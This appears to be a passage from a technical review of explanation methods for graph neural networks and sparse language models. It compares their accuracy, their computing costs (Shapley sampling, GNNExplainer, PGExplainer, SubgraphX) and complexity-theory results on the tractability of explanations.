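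To settle whether interpretability reduces accuracy on graphs, researchers would need to compare a readable model and a GNN on datasets where prediction depends on both features and connections. They would train each model with the real edges, with random edges and with no edges, using the same features, splits and tuning effort. They would also have to set a size limit for the readable model in advance and score the version that people will read, not an ensemble.

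Suppose the GNN scores 80% with edges and 70% without, and the readable model scores 76% and 68%. With edges, the readable model is four points less accurate. Two of those points come from handling connections less well, since edges add ten points to the GNN's score and only eight to the readable model's. The other two are the gap that exists even without edges, when the data is just a table.

The datasets for this comparison can't all be artificial. The B-cos network and GIN both solved Groß and colleagues' benzene task perfectly, but they were eight points apart on NCI1.

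## What each approach costs to compute

Ante-hoc methods do most of the computation for their explanations during training, while post-hoc methods need additional computation for each prediction they explain. Which approach needs less computation therefore depends on how many explanations people ask for.

As an illustration, suppose an ante-hoc design needs 10 more GPU-hours of training than an ordinary GNN and then explains its predictions at no extra cost. A post-hoc method for the ordinary GNN takes 3 seconds per explanation. The two cost the same at

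$$N = \frac{10 \times 3600}{3} = 12{,}000$$

explanations. With fewer, the post-hoc method is cheaper. A search that took 40 seconds per explanation would lower the figure to 900, and a gradient method that took 0.03 seconds would raise it to 1.2 million. If the bank retrained its model every month, it would need that many explanations every month.

Some ante-hoc models don't need extra training time. SymGraph, for example, trained faster than GIN on the NCI1 molecules. Others are slow. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (2025) attributes the heavy computation in two self-explaining networks, ProtGNN and PGIB, to the search for prototypes during training, but this paper proposes a competing method.

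Alkhatib, Ennadir and colleagues, in *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Tabular Data*, describe a network whose last step adds up one weighted number per feature, so each feature's contribution is available as soon as the network makes a prediction. They report that these contributions agree with Shapley values "without incurring any additional computational overhead". That claim covers only the explanations. The network still has to be trained, with six layers of message passing, on data that a small tree might handle.

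### Exact Shapley values and what sampling gives up

Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every subset of the players. If the players are the edges of a graph, 20 edges have $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ subsets, and each further edge doubles the number. At one millisecond per run, 20 edges would take about 17 minutes, 30 edges 12 days and 40 edges 35 years. Akkas and Azad (2024), in *GNNShap*, found that an average of 159 edges could affect each of a two-layer GNN's predictions on Cora, a citation network. A set of 159 edges has about $7 \times 10^{47}$ subsets.

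Sampling avoids this growth but introduces random error. In the loan example, debt had a Shapley value of 30 points, but a single random order of the features would give 20 or 40 with equal probability. The standard error after $k$ random orders is $10/\sqrt{k}$, so halving it takes four times as many runs. The error is 5 points after four orders and 1 point after 100.

GNNShap draws subsets of every size, runs the GNN on many of them at once, and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs. An earlier method, GraphSVX, mostly used very small and very large subsets. Akkas and Azad acknowledge that their sampling doesn't guarantee accuracy. Increasing the sample from 10,000 to 50,000 subsets raised the time to explain 100 Cora nodes from 6.7 to 22.6 seconds, but Fidelity-plus stayed at 0.206. The smaller sample was apparently enough to find the most important edges, though the values it gave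 them may still have been inaccurate.

Another option is to use the GNN's structure. Before the readout, each node's output depends only on nodes within a few steps. If the readout adds up those outputs, a method can compute Shapley values for each neighbourhood separately and add them together. Suppose a molecule has 30 atoms, and at most eight atoms affect each atom's output. The method then needs at most $30 \times 2^8 = 7{,}680$ runs, compared with about a billion for all subsets of 30 atoms.

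*Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses this idea in a method called GraphSHAP-IQ. On the paper's test datasets, the number of runs grew roughly in proportion to graph size. The saving was smaller for dense graphs, where a few steps may reach almost every node.

*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) instead trains a surrogate whose structure makes Shapley values quick to compute. On 20 small molecules, training took 4.1 seconds on average, and each later query took about 0.13 seconds, compared with 2.08 for GraphSHAP-IQ. The paper reports that the surrogate makes up its training time at five queries, though the average times alone suggest three. GraphSHAP-IQ also ran out of memory on all four large protein graphs tested, while the surrogate handled them all. The surrogate's values are approximate, so an analyst who needs only one explanation of a small molecule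 has little reason to use it.

### Optimising, training once and searching

GNNExplainer runs a new optimisation for every prediction, PGExplainer trains once, and SubgraphX runs a search, so their computing times differ widely. Akkas and Azad timed many of these methods on the first 100 test nodes of several networks, with an Nvidia Titan RTX graphics card. The table gives total times in seconds for two networks. Coauthor-CS is a network of researchers who have written papers together.

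| Method | Cora | Coauthor-CS |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency (gradients) | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| PGExplainer, once trained | 0.40 | 6.80 |
| PGExplainer's training | 22.5 | 1,832 |
| GNNShap, 10,000 subsets | 6.68 | 19.2 |
| GNNExplainer | 96.4 | 97.0 |
| PGM-Explainer | 734 | 8,118 |
| GraphSVX | 908 | 1,669 |

GNNExplainer takes about a second per node on both Cora and Coauthor-CS. PGExplainer has to be trained first, but then saves nearly all of that time. Counting training, it becomes faster overall after about 24 explanations on Cora and about 2,030 on Coauthor-CS. For Coauthor-CS, an analyst investigating a few suspicious predictions would do better with GNNExplainer, while a service that explains every prediction would soon save more time with PGExplainer than it spent on training.

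SubgraphX is much slower. Akkas and Azad left it out of the table because it took more than 6,000 seconds to explain 15 Cora nodes, or about 400 seconds each. *TopoSHAP* (2026) measured SubgraphX on a much newer card, the Nvidia H200, and found averages of 21 to 52 seconds per explanation. In the same tests, PGExplainer took 143 to 1,501 seconds to train, so it would take less total time than SubgraphX after at most about 70 explanations.

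Explaining a prediction with SubgraphX can take longer than training the model. Khan and Mobaraki, in *Interpretability Methods for Graph Neural Networks*, timed 12 explainers on the MUTAG molecules. SubgraphX took 12.4 seconds to explain a GIN prediction, enough time for the GIN to make about 160 passes through the training data at 0.076 seconds each.

Running times also depend on the size of the graph. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) measured 0.37 seconds for GNNExplainer on small artificial graphs and 61 seconds on a large one, using an Apple M1 Pro processor. GNN-LRP, which scores every path that information can take through the layers, took 16 seconds on the small graphs and would take an estimated more than $10^{11}$ seconds, or over 3,000 years, on the large one. A faster algorithm found the single most important path in 0.14 seconds.

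Surrogates also have computational bottlenecks. GraphLIME compares every pair of nearby nodes, so for 1,000 nodes it computes a million similarities per feature. In *HiSE* (2026), a study of networks with several types of node and edge, GraphLIME needed more memory than a 48-gigabyte graphics card has, so it had to run on an ordinary processor.

Counterfactual methods also differ in how much time they take to train and to produce counterfactuals. Villia and colleagues found that GIST was among the fastest at producing counterfactuals but slow to train, while RSGG-CE was fast at both. D4Explainer, which found counterfactuals for most molecules, took the longest to train on every dataset.

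### Slower explanations aren't always better

Spending more time on an explanation doesn't necessarily make it more faithful. Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, compared eight explainers on predictions about nodes and edges. To measure faithfulness, they deleted edges in the order that an explanation ranked them, and checked how often this reduced the GNN's output faster than deleting edges at random. They tested features similarly, replacing values instead of deleting them. A score of 0.5 is roughly what a random ranking would get. These are the results for node classification:

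| Method | Seconds per explanation | Features | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| GraphMask | 3.36 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

Input × gradient multiplies each input by the gradient of the output with respect to it. Nerini and colleagues found that its explanations were identical on every run, while those from GNNExplainer and GraphMask varied slightly. They recommend running those two methods several times before relying on the results, which multiplies the computing time. They excluded PGExplainer and SubgraphX, so their comparison doesn't show that gradient methods outperform every slower method. Gradient methods also need access to the model's internals, and in the chemical benchmark described earlier, they often highlighted atoms when no atom should have stood out.

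Whether a method is fast enough depends on when people need the explanation. *Efficient Code Analysis via Graph Representation Learning-Guided Large Language Models* (2026) uses GNNExplainer to select suspicious parts of software packages. This step adds about 10 seconds per package, much of it for starting the program and loading the model. The delay is acceptable because the system checks new releases in the background.

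*KONTOGRAPH* (2026) describes a money-laundering detection system that has 200 milliseconds to retrieve the data, score a payment and explain the score. The paper says that search and per-prediction optimisation are orders of magnitude too slow. This is true of SubgraphX, but GNNExplainer takes about a second on Cora, which is only around five times the limit. The system's designers run the slow search in advance and train a model to predict its results in one step. The explanations therefore approximate the search results, which are themselves approximations. The paper argues that anyone who uses these explanations must publish how far they depart from the original model.

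*Enhancing Explainability of Graph Neural Networks Through Conceptual and Structural Analyses* (Bui, 2024) combines the two approaches by training interpretable components alongside an opaque GNN. These components can then quickly explain the GNN's predictions. But if the GNN makes the decisions, the explanations are still post-hoc, so the extra training doesn't guarantee that they are faithful.

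### Which explanations are tractable

Computational complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size. In 2020 Pablo Barceló, who also led the work on GNNs and logic, and three co-authors applied it to explanations. They asked how hard it is to answer three questions about a prediction when every feature is yes or no:

- What is the smallest number of features that must change to alter the prediction?
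- What is the smallest sufficient reason, meaning the smallest set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other values are?
- If only some features are known, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to a given prediction?

Their results depend on the type of model:

| Question | Linear rule | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes | Tractable | Tractable | NP-complete |
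| Smallest sufficient reason | Tractable | NP-complete | Harder than NP-complete |
| Number of ways | #P-complete | Tractable | #P-complete |

"Tractable" means that an algorithm can always find the answer in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Nobody has found such an algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. #P-complete problems are counting problems that are at least as hard. Calling a problem "harder than NP-complete" also assumes that two levels of difficulty are different, which researchers believe but have not proved.

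An algorithm can easily find the fewest changes that would alter a decision tree's decision. For each leaf with a different decision, it counts how many of the applicant's values conflict with the path to that leaf, then reports the lowest count. For a linear rule, it changes features one at a time, starting with the one that moves the score furthest towards the other decision. Neither method works for a neural network, because the effect of one change can depend on all the others.

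The result for sufficient reasons in decision trees is more surprising. A tree's path can include unnecessary conditions, so it isn't always the sufficient reason it seems to be. In the bank's small tree, applicant 3's path was "missed payments are below two and debt is above 20". Debt above 20 is sufficient for refusal on its own, because the tree also refuses anyone with two or more missed payments.

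For a decision tree, an algorithm can easily remove unnecessary conditions from a reason one at a time, because it only has to check whether the remaining conditions still rule out every leaf with a different decision. It stops when no more conditions can be removed. However, a different set of features might give a shorter reason, and finding the shortest one is NP-complete. For a neural network, even checking whether a proposed reason is sufficient is intractable in general.

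These are worst-case results, so they matter little for a tree with five tests. A tractable problem can also be slow when the model is very large. A decision tree that detects triangles in a 20-node graph has at least half a million leaves, and an algorithm may have to check most of them for every explanation.

Shahaf Bassan, Guy Amir and Guy Katz extended this work to global explanations in 2024. They looked for the smallest set of features that determines all of a model's predictions. This is easier than finding the smallest sufficient reason for one prediction if the model is a decision tree or neural network, but harder if it is a linear rule, whose individual predictions are easy to explain. In a linear rule, a feature with a small weight matters only if some combination of the other features brings the score close enough to the threshold for it to change the decision. Checking whether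 such a combination exists is a classic hard problem.

In 2025 Bassan and colleagues found that computing explanations is tractable for ensembles of a few decision trees but intractable for large ensembles, even when each tree is tiny. This supports treating SymGraph's random forest as a different kind of model from its single tree.

How hard Shapley values are to compute also depends on the model. Guy Van den Broeck and colleagues proved in 2021 that if the features are independent, exact SHAP values can be computed efficiently for linear regression and decision trees but not for logistic regression. Logistic regression differs from linear regression only in applying a function that turns the weighted sum of the features into a probability. A model that is easy to read may therefore still be hard to explain with a particular method.

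One way around these results is to train a network to explain its own predictions. In 2025, Bassan, Eliav and Gur trained a network to output a small set of features with each prediction, rewarding it when the set was sufficient. They report that this is much faster than post-hoc search, but the training doesn't guarantee that every set is sufficient.

### The cost of finding a good tree

Readable models can also be hard to train. Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved in 1976 that constructing an optimal decision tree is NP-complete. They defined the optimal tree as the one that identifies every object with the fewest tests on average. Searching through all possible trees doesn't work because there are too many. With ten yes-or-no features and no repeated test on any path, there are 810 full trees two tests deep, 3.3 million three tests deep, and about 19 trillion four tests deep.

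Modern algorithms avoid most of this search by proving that whole groups of trees can't contain the best one, as CORELS does for rule lists. Rudin's group has also used opaque models to speed up the search. In 2022 McTavish and colleagues first trained an ensemble of boosted trees, then used it to guess which thresholds were worth considering and how accurate a small tree could be. This made the search faster by several orders of magnitude. The result is still an ante-hoc model, because the ensemble isn't used to make the final predictions.

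Graphs make the search larger because each feature allows many possible tests. TREE-G can evaluate up to 160 quantities per node feature at each split. Even with only one threshold per quantity, ten features would give up to 1,600 possible tests and about 4 billion full trees two tests deep. Greedy training avoids this search.

Models and explanations that use motifs also have to find them. Deciding whether one graph contains another is NP-complete when the pattern can be any size. For a fixed pattern, the search time is manageable but can still be long. An algorithm looking for a ring of six atoms in a molecule of 25 would check about 128 million candidates if it tried every ordered choice of six atoms. Following the bonds reduces this to at most 8,100 paths, because each atom has at most four neighbours.

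This is why the theoretical difficulty often matters little for molecules. *Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features* (2025) likewise reports that matching is fast in practice for small explanation graphs, although it can be hard in the worst case. Large patterns in dense social networks are harder to match. SymGraph avoids exact matching by comparing codes.

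### Language models with few connections

The largest test of ante-hoc design so far is in language models. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published a study of weight-sparse transformers. Transformers are the neural networks behind most language models, and their weights determine how strongly their units affect one another. In an ordinary transformer, almost all the weights are non-zero, so each unit connects to thousands of others. Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained non-zero.

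They then gave the models simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as many units as they could while the model still performed well, replacing each removed unit's output with its average value. The remaining units and their connections form a circuit.

A person can follow the steps of the circuit for quotation marks. In an early layer, one unit detects the opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. A later attention unit uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching mark. The circuit could do the task when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they removed the circuit. The circuit was therefore both sufficient and necessary for the task, at least under this way of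 removing units.

Across the tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with similar overall performance. One circuit also helped the researchers predict mistakes. It measured how deeply brackets were nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text, so the researchers expected a long list to dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and it did.

Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. One reason is that graphics cards are designed to multiply full tables of numbers, so scattered zeros do little to speed them up.

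The break-even calculation for GNNs doesn't apply to sparse models, because a sparse model takes more computation every time someone uses it. Suppose an ordinary model takes one unit of computation per answer and 500 per post-hoc explanation. Giving 1,000 answers and explaining ten of them takes 6,000 units. A sparse model that takes 100 times as much computation to run needs 100,000 units for the same answers, even if its explanations need no extra computation. It would use less computation only if people wanted explanations for about a fifth of the answers or more, and that doesn't count the extra training.

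The sparse models are also small. Larger ones gave a better combination of ability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. The tasks were much simpler than writing a program or answering a medical question, so the results don't show that people could follow the circuits of a model able to do those things.

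Gao and colleagues also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with learned connections that translate between their internal numbers. Researchers can then translate a change to a readable unit in the sparse model into a change in the original. This would avoid running a sparse model for every answer, but it makes the sparse model a surrogate, and researchers would have to test its faithfulness to the original. The results are preliminary.

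Simplifying a model that already works takes less compute. In December 2025 Florent Draye and colleagues reported that further training could remove more than 99% of the attention connections between words in a language model without making its predictions noticeably worse. The circuits for particular tasks then had far fewer connections. But this method leaves the weights dense, so it is easier to see which words the model passes information between than what it does with that information.
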